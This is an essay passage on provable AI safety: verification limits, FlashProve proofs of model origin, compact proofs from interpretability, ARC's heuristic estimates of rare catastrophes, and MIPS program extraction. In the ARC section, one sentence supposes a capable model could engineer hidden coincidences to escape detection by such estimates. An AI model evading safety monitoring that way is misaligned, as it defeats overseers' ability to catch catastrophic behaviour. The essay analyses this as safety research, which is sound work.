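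In the twenty-layer example, the proof was difficult only because of how the function was written. Anyone who works out what the network computes can replace it with the single expression ReLU(x) and then prove in one line that the output stays between 0 and 1.

But the example has a short equivalent because it was built to have one. Any network can be turned into code, since the software that runs it is already code, with the weights as a very long list of constants. Verifying that program is as hard as verifying the network. The argument about learning and execution shows that a network isn't needed at run time, but not that a simpler program exists. Tegmark and Omohundro need a simpler program, because they complain that the insides of language models are "far too messy" to verify. Extraction could remove the mess if it is mostly a by-product of training. But if it reflects thousands of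 special cases that the model needs in order to write well, the code will contain them too.

### The objection from undecidability

Some critics think the search for provably safe programs cannot succeed, for a more basic reason. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

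No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send an email. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its email switched off and then sends one email. The new program sends an email exactly if P stops, so such a checker could always tell whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. In their definitions, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

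In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system A has to say whether programs stop. Someone writes a program G that asks A whether G stops. If A answers yes, G loops forever. Otherwise G stops. If A is safe, it never makes false claims, so it never answers yes, and G always stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, so people can solve a problem that A can't. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of always being right.

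The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on its definitions, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser ones could still be useful in practice. Even a system that can do everything people can do except answer trick questions about itself would not count as an AGI by their standard. The same trick works on people. If a careful mathematician takes the place of A, she can't truthfully tell G that it will stop, although everyone watching can see that it will. "Safe" here means only that the system makes no false claims, so the theorem doesn't bear directly on a proof that a program never exceeds a dose or opens a valve.

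The general objection from undecidability also has a good answer. Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a checker that gives the right verdict on *every* program. Tegmark and Omohundro need only a checker that accepts programs accompanied by a valid proof and rejects everything else. Omohundro gives this answer when people raise the halting problem.

Suppose a program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this program always stops, so the checker would reject it, even though it may in fact always stop, and an engineer would have to use something else. The checker would accept a program that counts down from such a number to zero, because it is easy to prove that it stops.

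This rule forbids some safe programs. That matters little if a program that can be proved safe can do the same job, but if the only known way to do the job is a large neural network, the rule leaves no known way to do it. The obstacle to proving things about such a network is the length of the proof, as with other finite systems. The obstacle isn't undecidability, because a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation after a fixed number of steps.

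### A proof about a 400-billion-weight model

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces proofs about a model far larger than any in the verification competition, but these proofs concern a different question. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, they prove that a specific model generated a specific reply. A customer who pays for an expensive model can't otherwise tell whether a middleman has substituted a cheaper one.

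The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches a proof to each reply, which anyone can check against the fingerprint without seeing the weights. Anthropic tested this method, called FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, and producing one takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

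The difference in scale comes from what each proof has to cover. If M is the model, x a prompt and y a reply, FlashProve proves that

M(x) = y

for one x that has already been run. The calculation has a definite list of steps, and the proof shows that the provider carried them out correctly. Neural network verification has to show that M(x) meets a condition for *every* x in a region, including inputs that nobody has ever tried. The number of weights makes a single run longer. It doesn't multiply the cases.

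A FlashProve proof therefore doesn't show whether a reply is safe. If the model explains how to make a nerve agent, the proof confirms that this model, and no other, gave the explanation. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) makes the same point about truth, since the system links a reply to a model without checking that the content is true. The provider generates the proof after the reply, so a tampered answer can also reach the user before anyone detects it.

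Even as a proof of origin, the system has limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only for models that use a fraction of their weights for each token. It covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and makes no random choices, so a reply from the ordinary version could differ. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean that the protocol is sound, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

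FlashProve could still be useful to anyone who managed to certify a network. The certificate would apply to one exact set of weights, and customers would need a way to know that the provider was running those weights. Outside evaluators already have this problem with ordinary tests, because they can't confirm that the model they examined is the one the public gets.

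## Using an understanding of the network to shorten the proof

The tools in the verification competition don't use any understanding of how a network does its task, which is partly why they have to check so many cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use interpretability to reduce that number in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They kept the network, worked out from its weights how it does its task, and used this to prove that it gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right. A compact proof is a proof of this kind that is much shorter than checking every input.

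### The verifier

A compact proof relies on a program, the verifier, that takes the network's weights θ and a description π of how the network works, and returns a number. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, give the clearest statement of the condition it must meet. For any weights and any description,

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ).

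Researchers prove this once, with ordinary mathematics, and anyone can then run the verifier on a particular network. Because the condition holds for every π, a false description can make the number too low to be useful but never too high. So, as with a formal proof, nobody has to trust the researcher who supplied the description.

Two verifiers need no description of how the network works. One always returns 0, which is correct but useless as a guarantee. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. The full proof includes a record of the verifier's run, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. They measure the guarantee's tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to write a verifier that is much faster than checking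 every input and nearly as tight.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each item in its input. The networks got 99.92% of inputs right on average. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The researchers chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which they could check every input.

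The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number smaller by one. If the sequence contains a 50 and a 49 and the rest are much smaller, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight. If there are three 49s, the 50 still gets just over half. The output weights then raise each number's score in proportion to its attention weight, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly affects the result.

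The first big saving comes from the way the votes add up. Take a sequence whose largest number is m and whose last number is q, and call the other two a and b. Ignoring order, the network prefers m to a particular wrong answer exactly when a certain sum is positive, and the sum has one term for each number in the sequence:

c + g(a) + g(b),

where c collects the terms for m and q. This is the average of c + 2g(a) and c + 2g(b). If the network is right when both remaining numbers are a, and also when both are b, it must be right when one is a and the other is b.

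The verifier therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, and each needs only a few variants. The verifier assumes the least favourable order for each sequence. It also reuses many intermediate results, so the whole check takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running every input would take. The verifier counts a sequence as wrong whenever it can't show that the network gets it right, and it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

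This step needs little knowledge of what training produced, since the sum has the same form in any transformer of this type. The researchers had to use the weights themselves to go below 64³. The attention table, which gives the score of every number for every possible last number, is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Because attention rises steeply with the size of a number, the verifier can also treat all the numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for it.

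Bounding the parts of a calculation separately can make a guarantee much weaker, because the worst cases may never occur together. Suppose a margin is the sum of two parts, f and g. In one case f is 10 and g is within 0.1 of 0, and in the other f is 0 and g is within 0.1 of 10. The sum is never below 9.9. But adding the lowest f, 0, to the lowest g, −0.1, gives a bound of −0.1, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. If the verifier first moves the average of g in each case over to f, then f is 10 in both cases, the rest of g is never below −0.1, and the bound is 9.9. In the networks, this trick doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

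| What the verifier checks | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, after moving averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The researchers tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind, and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees. The shorter proofs also left fewer of the network's quantities unexplained. Among strategies that replaced the attention table with its main pattern, the guarantee was tighter for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. So among proofs of the same length, a tighter guarantee is some evidence of a more faithful explanation.

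The computation saved grows quickly with the size of the input. The researchers reused the 34-million-operation strategy on networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. There are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers, and running a network on all of them would take around 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The verifier took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

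### Structureless error

One part of these networks bypasses the attention head and has almost no effect on the answer. When Gross and colleagues replaced it with a simple approximation and bounded the approximation error in the most obvious way, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to about 0.0003%. A tighter bound on the same error raised it to 63.3%.

The researchers call such leftovers structureless because they are small and have no pattern that anyone can describe. They can measure how large each leftover is, but without a pattern, showing how it combines with leftovers elsewhere in the network would take a lot of computation, so the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

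The attention table is a severe example of this problem. It is the product of several matrices, and approximating the whole product by its main pattern leaves a small error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the verifier must then allow for the possibility that the error from one matrix points in exactly the direction that the next matrix magnifies most. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying out the matrices would show how the errors actually combine, but it would require the computation that approximating them separately was meant to avoid.

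Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each of 100 layers multiplies a signal by some factor, and an explanation gets every factor right to within 1%. In the worst case, every factor is 1% too high, and the result is too large by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the result will typically be off by about 10%. A proof has to allow for the factor of 2.7 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel. General-purpose bounds on networks get looser with depth for much the same reason, and an explanation helps only with the parts of the network it covers.

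Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, humanly understandable reason why the errors don't compound. If they are right, better interpretability tools may not be enough to make this kind of proof work. They say it is an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, but think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can scale.

### Rearrangements and MLP layers

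Wu and colleagues applied the method to the task on which the two groups that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe had contradicted each other. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. One group thought that the networks represented rearrangements as matrices and multiplied them, while the other thought that they sorted rearrangements into families called cosets.

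Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. The weights encode the corners of a regular shape, and each rearrangement swaps the corners around. For four objects, one such shape is a tetrahedron, while the shape for five objects has five corners and needs four dimensions. If a network follows this scheme exactly, its score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. All 14,400 pairs are then equivalent, so a single run of the network is enough to check them all.

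No trained network follows the scheme exactly, so the verifier builds an idealised network that does. It computes the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, then proves a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the limit, the real network must be right too. As in the earlier example, this splits a network's output into an understood part f and a remainder r, but now with a proved limit on r.

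The researchers trained 100 networks with a single hidden layer. Checking every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks with no guarantee departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. A separate verifier, built from the coset explanation, guaranteed 0% for every network.

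The method therefore gave a clear result where earlier tests had not. The coset group had supported its explanation by altering parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not work by cosets, and the results still appeared to support the coset explanation. A low guarantee is weaker evidence, because an explanation may be partly right while the verifier built from it gives a lower guarantee than necessary. Wu and colleagues concede this about their own coset verifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's praise for such proofs is not entirely independent, because Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement study.

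Larger transformers also contain MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons like those in the rearrangement networks. The networks that found the largest number had none. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues studied MLP layers in 2024 in networks trained on clock arithmetic, and found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve by adding up slices. Mathematicians have long known how to bound the error of such sums, so Yip and colleagues could bound the network's error in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

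These are still small networks, and a programmer could write a short program for any of their tasks. The methods also required researchers to first find a neat mathematical description of nearly everything that mattered in the network, and nobody has such a description for a language model.

### How much a partial guarantee is worth

Random testing is a better way to estimate average accuracy than compact proofs. A few thousand random tests would show with great confidence that a typical network for finding the largest of four numbers is more than 99% accurate, while the 34-million-operation proof guarantees only 95.3%. But random tests can't show which untested inputs are safe. The verifier checks inputs in groups, so a developer could let the network answer only the inputs that the proof covers and refuse the rest. For the covered inputs, the developer would have a certificate in the strict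 sense, even against an adversary who chooses among them.

The price is that the network would refuse about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although it gets only about 13,000 of them wrong.

Tegmark and Omohundro's critique therefore needs a small correction, since a partial explanation with a proved limit on the effect of the unexplained part can support a certificate that covers fewer inputs or promises less. But understanding a network well doesn't ensure a useful guarantee. The researchers knew that the part of the network that bypasses the attention head barely matters, yet a careless bound on it still removed nearly all of the guarantee.

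This work also gives interpretability researchers a measure of their explanations that they can't easily inflate. An explanation that merely sounds right scores badly. This helped Wu and colleagues, who realized only when the proofs failed that they didn't understand half of their networks.

Gross and colleagues can prove things about any measure of performance that someone can write down formally. Such a measure is easy to write for these tasks because they have exact right answers, such as the largest of four numbers. But it's also easy to write a one-line program that finds the largest of four numbers, with no unexplained leftovers to bound, and by 2024 Tegmark and others were already extracting programs automatically from very small networks. Compact proofs are most attractive for networks where nobody can write or extract such a program, and those networks also have the most unexplained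 leftovers.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work by Gross and colleagues. In an older post, ARC describes its own research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. It has since focused on getting around structureless error by giving up strict proof.

In the example with 100 layers, a proof must allow for errors that all add up in the same direction. A heuristic argument instead treats the errors as unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and estimates a typical error of about 10%. Mathematicians reason this way when they predict that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. The estimate can be wrong, but ARC hopes that whenever it is, some structure explains why, and that researchers can find that structure and correct the estimate.

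The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates mainly for rare disasters. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions to hold at once. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who understands the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in all.

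The post also sets out a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same computing time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this precisely, but the main idea is that the algorithm may never assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. If it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it may not conclude that the average is 1 unless something in the explanation supports that. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which sets its approach apart from nearly all other interpretability research.

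The principle already holds, at least on average, for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks of plain neuron layers with random, untrained weights. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 3,400 draws to get typically within 0.01 of that. Their algorithm carries this kind of calculation through the whole network. At each layer it tracks the averages, the correlations between neurons and, if more accuracy is needed, a series of corrections for departures from a bell curve.

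For the same number of operations in networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's mean squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Overheads take up most of the current code's running time, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations, though the researchers expect to be able to fix that.

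The result on rare events is the most relevant to safety. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 random samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many random samples would almost always contain no such event, so someone relying on them might conclude that it never happens.

A theorem supports the advantage over sampling for wide enough networks of any fixed depth, but it concerns the average over random weights and assumes simplified neurons, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that a method for random weights will miss. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because of this structure.

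Nobody has shown how to extend the method to networks like those in use. *Competing with sampling* mentions progress on trained two-layer networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier work by people at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that methods that look inside small transformers beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team has since moved to simpler networks with random weights, which suggests that it found trained networks hard to work with. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve ARC's estimates, also for random networks.

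The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's own views, says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to correct an estimate. It says continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

He also explains why ARC wants to watch a network while it trains, not only study the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can practically learn more from it than its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, neither analyzing the finished network nor extracting readable code from it would work.

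Even if ARC succeeds, its estimates won't be the certificates that Tegmark and Omohundro want. If the three conditions in the example always occur together and nobody has noticed, the true probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Worst-case proofs are weak because they have to allow for such coincidences, and a capable model might create them to escape detection. ARC proposes to look for this kind of structure while training is creating it, and to train the model until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small.

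## Extracting a program from a small network, step by step

Compact proofs and heuristic arguments both leave the network in use, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace it with a program. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), whose last author is Tegmark, presents a method for doing this as a proof of concept. The method is called MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. The researchers trained a network for each of 62 small tasks, and software then worked out each network's algorithm and wrote it in Python, without anyone inspecting the network. The Python was correct for 32 of the tasks.

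### The smallest network that can do the task

MIPS uses recurrent neural networks, which read a list one entry at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory. If x is the current entry, h the memory and y the output, then at step i

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where f and g are small networks themselves. To keep a running total, for example, the memory needs only one number. The function f adds each new entry to it, and g copies it out.

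A smaller network is easier to turn into code, so MIPS first looks for the smallest one that can learn the task. It describes a network's size by how many numbers the memory holds and by the width and depth of each of f and g. The allowed ranges give about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks by simplicity. Depth counts most, then the size of the memory, then width. For each size it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting weights and accepts the size if any of them gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then works back towards smaller sizes by repeatedly halving the range.

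The smallest network by this ranking isn't always the simplest to understand. For the task of telling whether the last two bits (zeros or ones) contain an odd number of ones, the search selected a network with a memory of one number and a layer of 229 neurons. For the harder task of doing this with the last three bits, it selected one with a memory of two numbers and only five neurons.

MIPS therefore trains its own networks instead of starting from an existing one, and chooses the network that should be easiest to interpret.

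### Removing accidental complexity

Even the smallest network's weights usually look random, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A network that adds up a list can store the total, twice the total, or 884 minus the total, as long as the output function g reverses the change. One of the extracted programs starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

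A memory with several numbers can also mix them together. If f has no ReLUs, it has the form f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b. Anyone can then replace the memory h by Ah, where A is any matrix that has an inverse, and adjust the weights to match. W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, and the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to look for a tidy version of the network, and always applies the same five transformations in the same order:

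1. *Whitening* rescales the memory so that its numbers vary equally and independently across the training data. Its only purpose is to make the next calculation more stable.
2. *Jordan normal form* chooses A so that the numbers in the memory affect each other as little as possible.
3. *Toeplitz* uses the choices of A that would leave W unchanged to simplify V, which controls how inputs enter the memory.
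4. *De-biasing* removes constants that the next step would discard anyway, and corrects g to compensate.
5. *Quantization* rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

Only the rounding can change what the network computes.

The Jordan step has to allow some numbers to depend on others. A network that outputs the sum of the last two entries must remember the latest entry, a, and the one before it, b. At each step b takes the old value of a, and a takes the new entry. No choice of A can separate the two completely, because b depends on a. The Jordan form permits this kind of dependence and little else. But a tiny change in one weight can produce a quite different Jordan form, and training never gets the weights exactly right. The researchers therefore set a tolerance of 0.7, below which the software treats a number as zero.

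The transformations can make the extracted code much simpler. In an example from Michaud and colleagues, the program for summing the last five numbers, extracted without the transformations, updates five variables using rules such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With them, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. On some tasks, whether MIPS succeeded at all depended on the transformations.

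### From points to bits and integers

When the inputs are bits or whole numbers from a limited range and the lists have a fixed length, the memory can take only finitely many values, so f and g are in principle lookup tables. But the entries are points with untidy decimal coordinates, so MIPS has to find a clean label for each one. It runs the network on many examples, records the memory after every step, and looks for one of two patterns.

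If the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS treats the memory as a set of bits. Nothing labels which cluster stands for which combination of bits, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 4! = 24 assignments for two bits, 8! = 40,320 for three and 16!, or about 21 trillion, for four, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical.

The other pattern is an evenly spaced grid, or integer lattice, which suggests that the memory holds whole numbers. With a single number in the memory, the points lie on a line. Suppose they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, all of which are multiples of 1.5, so

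1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7 = 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2.

MIPS can now replace the four points with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The missing 3 doesn't matter, because some values may never come up in training.

MIPS finds the spacing with Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which divides one number by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For gaps of 4.5 and 3.0, the first remainder is 1.5, which divides 3.0 exactly, so the spacing is 1.5. Trained networks are noisier. If the gaps were 4.51 and 3.01, the remainders would be 1.50 and then 0.01, and the exact method would return a spacing of 0.01 instead of about 1.5. MIPS therefore treats remainders below a cutoff as zero. It tries a range of cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the most compact description of the points.

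When the memory holds two numbers, the grid lies in a plane, usually stretched and slanted, and MIPS looks for the smallest parallelogram that generates it. The points don't determine where counting should start or in which direction the labels should increase, so the labels can be unintuitive. For example, the extracted program for repeating the current number stores 99 minus that number, then subtracts the stored value from 99.

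### Finding the formulas

MIPS now has tables of bits or integers and looks for short formulas that reproduce them. This is called symbolic regression.

When the variables are bits, MIPS can always find a formula, because it can list every combination of inputs for which the answer is 1 and join them with "or". If the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1, MIPS also writes a rule in terms of that count. It keeps the shortest version.

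For integers, MIPS first checks whether a linear formula with rounded coefficients fits. If none does, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from the variables, constants and ten operations, which include addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. For example, the formula |a| − c uses four symbols: a, the absolute value, c and the minus sign. MIPS accepts a formula if it matches 100 data points. If no formula does, MIPS inserts a placeholder, and the resulting program runs but gives wrong answers.

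The last step is to insert the formulas into a ready-made Python loop that reads the inputs one at a time.

### Binary addition

One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of ten bits with the lowest bit first. The network that MIPS found has two numbers in its memory, four neurons in f, and 33 weights in total, counting the constants.

The researchers recorded about 10,000 memory states, which form four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, so two bits are enough to identify the cluster. Of the 24 ways to assign two-bit values to the clusters, the one with the shortest program makes one bit, a, the output digit and the other, b, the carry. The memory has to hold the output digit because g reads the answer from there, although the next step doesn't use it.

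If s and t are the two input bits at the current position, the extracted rules are

new a = b ⊕ s ⊕ t
new b = 1 if b + s + t > 1, otherwise 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the new a is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. This is how children learn to add on paper, but in base two. Engineers call it a ripple-carry adder because the carry passes from one digit to the next.

Adding 3 and 1 shows how the program works. Written with the lowest bit first, the number 3 is 1, 1, 0 and the number 1 is 1, 0, 0.

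| Position | Carry in | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Total | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

### Proving the adder correct

Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the adder works. The programmer writes statements about the code alongside it, and the verifier tries to prove them automatically. Here, the specification requires the output to match the result of Dafny's own arithmetic on the same two ten-bit numbers.

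As with the sorting program, the proof needs an invariant. The main one is that there is a carry into a position exactly when both input bits at the previous position were 1, or when only one of them was 1 and the output there was 0. Dafny confirmed that this holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. A person could write this invariant because MIPS had turned the memory into a variable that behaves as a carry.

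A short calculation shows why the program is right. At every position,

s + t + carry in = output bit + 2 × carry out.

Multiply the equation for the first position by 1, the second by 2, the third by 4 and so on, then add them all up. Each carry out cancels the next carry in. For lists of length n, this leaves

first number + second number = output + 2ⁿ × last carry.

So the output is the correct sum, except that the program drops any carry out of the last position. With ten bits, 1,023 + 1 gives 0. Dafny's ten-bit addition drops the same carry, so the program still meets its specification.

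The Dafny proof covers only pairs of lists with exactly ten entries each, although Tegmark said in a 2023 talk that it showed the algorithm adds "any numbers whatsoever". The calculation above does support that claim about the algorithm. There are only 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such pairs, and an ordinary computer could test them all in seconds, so the proof adds little assurance about this particular adder. It is more useful as evidence that the steps from training a network to producing a verified program can be connected.

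People translated the Python into Dafny and wrote the specification and the invariants, and only the final check was automatic. The theorem is about the Dafny version, so it doesn't strictly cover the Python that MIPS produced. Comparing the two is easy for a twelve-line program but would be much harder for a long one. Michaud and colleagues say that this step should ideally be automated. They verified only the adder, out of 32 correct programs.

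### Results on 62 tasks

The researchers compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. They showed GPT-4 Turbo lists of ten numbers from the training data and asked it to find the rule and write a Python program. It had three attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. There were 13 tasks that only MIPS solved, 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved, and 19 that neither solved.

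The near-tie is weak evidence of whether MIPS or GPT-4 Turbo is the better programmer, and Michaud and colleagues write that their benchmark can never show MIPS outperforming a language model. Language models can write complicated programs far beyond what MIPS can produce. The two also had very different information, since each MIPS network trained on at least 40 million examples and GPT-4 Turbo had only a short sample. GPT-4 Turbo solved the tasks of summing the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the last two or three, which suggests that luck played a part.

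Still, MIPS found some things GPT-4 Turbo missed. In one task, the input is a list of forces on an object that is also subject to constant gravity, and the output is the object's position after each step. The extracted program has a variable that equals 72 minus the object's velocity. The outputs contained only positions, so the network learned to track velocity without being shown it.

The paper lists which part of MIPS each task calls for, and the scores differ enormously between them:

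| What the task calls for | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Formulas on bits | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| A search for other formulas | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Beyond what MIPS is expected to solve | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS is therefore very good at recovering linear rules, reasonably good with bits, and poor at most other things. Fourteen of its 32 successes are programs that repeat an earlier entry or add up entries.

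The choice of tasks also affects the score. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand, aiming for a varied set that a recurrent network could learn, and kept at most six from any family of similar tasks. They then dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy. So 32 out of 62 is the success rate for extraction once training has worked. The chance that MIPS would solve a new task from scratch must be lower if any tasks were dropped.

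### Where the method failed

Some tasks ask for a running total modulo some number, as on a clock face. MIPS found the program for modulo 3 but not for modulo 4 through 8. It could add in base two but not in bases three to seven. It also failed on all three tasks that ask for the most common number so far, and on the tasks that ask for the smallest or largest. The researchers had included these tasks partly because they expected networks with ReLUs to learn them easily. The networks did learn them, but MIPS couldn't turn what they had learned into code.

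Michaud and colleagues give two main causes of failure, one of which is noise. The memory may be close to a clean grid, but a few points end up with the wrong integer. A person could often guess the rule from the resulting table and ignore the bad entries, but MIPS needs a formula that fits the whole table, so one wrong entry can make it fail. This happened on a task that involves computing the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers, and many other failures were also near misses. The researchers suggest extracting the rule from examples with a smaller range of numbers, where the noise should matter less.

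The other cause is that some networks don't store information as whole numbers. MIPS assumes that the memory takes a limited set of separate values, but on the majority tasks the networks used quantities that vary continuously, so there was no grid to find. The researchers think that allowing decimal variables in the programs would probably help.

The limits of the formula search may explain some failures too. In base three, the natural formula for the output digit is the remainder when carry + s + t is divided by 3. That takes seven symbols in MIPS's notation, and the search stops at six. The formulas for the clock-face counters take only five, so an earlier step probably failed for those. The counter for 8 has eight states, which three bits could represent, but the smallest network that learned it had a memory of 67 numbers.

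Some extractions failed for reasons other than the size of the network. The network for adding in base three, for example, has only one more neuron than the binary adder and made no errors in testing. But MIPS succeeded only on very small networks. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the largest of these had about 900 weights.

### What this does for the provable-safety argument

MIPS is a working example of Tegmark and Omohundro's division of labour, in which a network learns the task and ordinary code then performs it, so there is no unexplained part of the network whose effect has to be bounded. But extraction only sometimes removes the mess that makes networks hard to verify. For the sum of the last five numbers, the mess came from how the network happened to store things, and the transformations removed it. For other tasks it ended up in the code. The program for the "and" of two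 bits should be a single operation, but MIPS's version keeps two bits of memory and has a formula with six clauses, one of which depends on earlier inputs in a way that never affects the answer. It is correct, and Dafny could presumably verify it, but it is hard to read. The program for the sum of the last seven numbers has seven variables, and a reader has to trace it for several steps to see that it keeps a total of the last six numbers and adds the seventh separately.

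The experiment doesn't show that extraction can recover an algorithm that people don't already know. Michaud and colleagues point out that MIPS learns from examples without human code, so it could in principle discover new algorithms, but a competent programmer could write all 62 of these programs directly. The researchers judged each program by its answers, which they could check because they had generated the correct ones themselves. Most of what people want from AI also lacks the agreed specification that addition has.

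The MIPS results also don't show that anyone can extract a program from an existing network. MIPS searches for a tiny network that learns one task perfectly, whereas most networks in use are large, do many tasks and make mistakes.

### Later work

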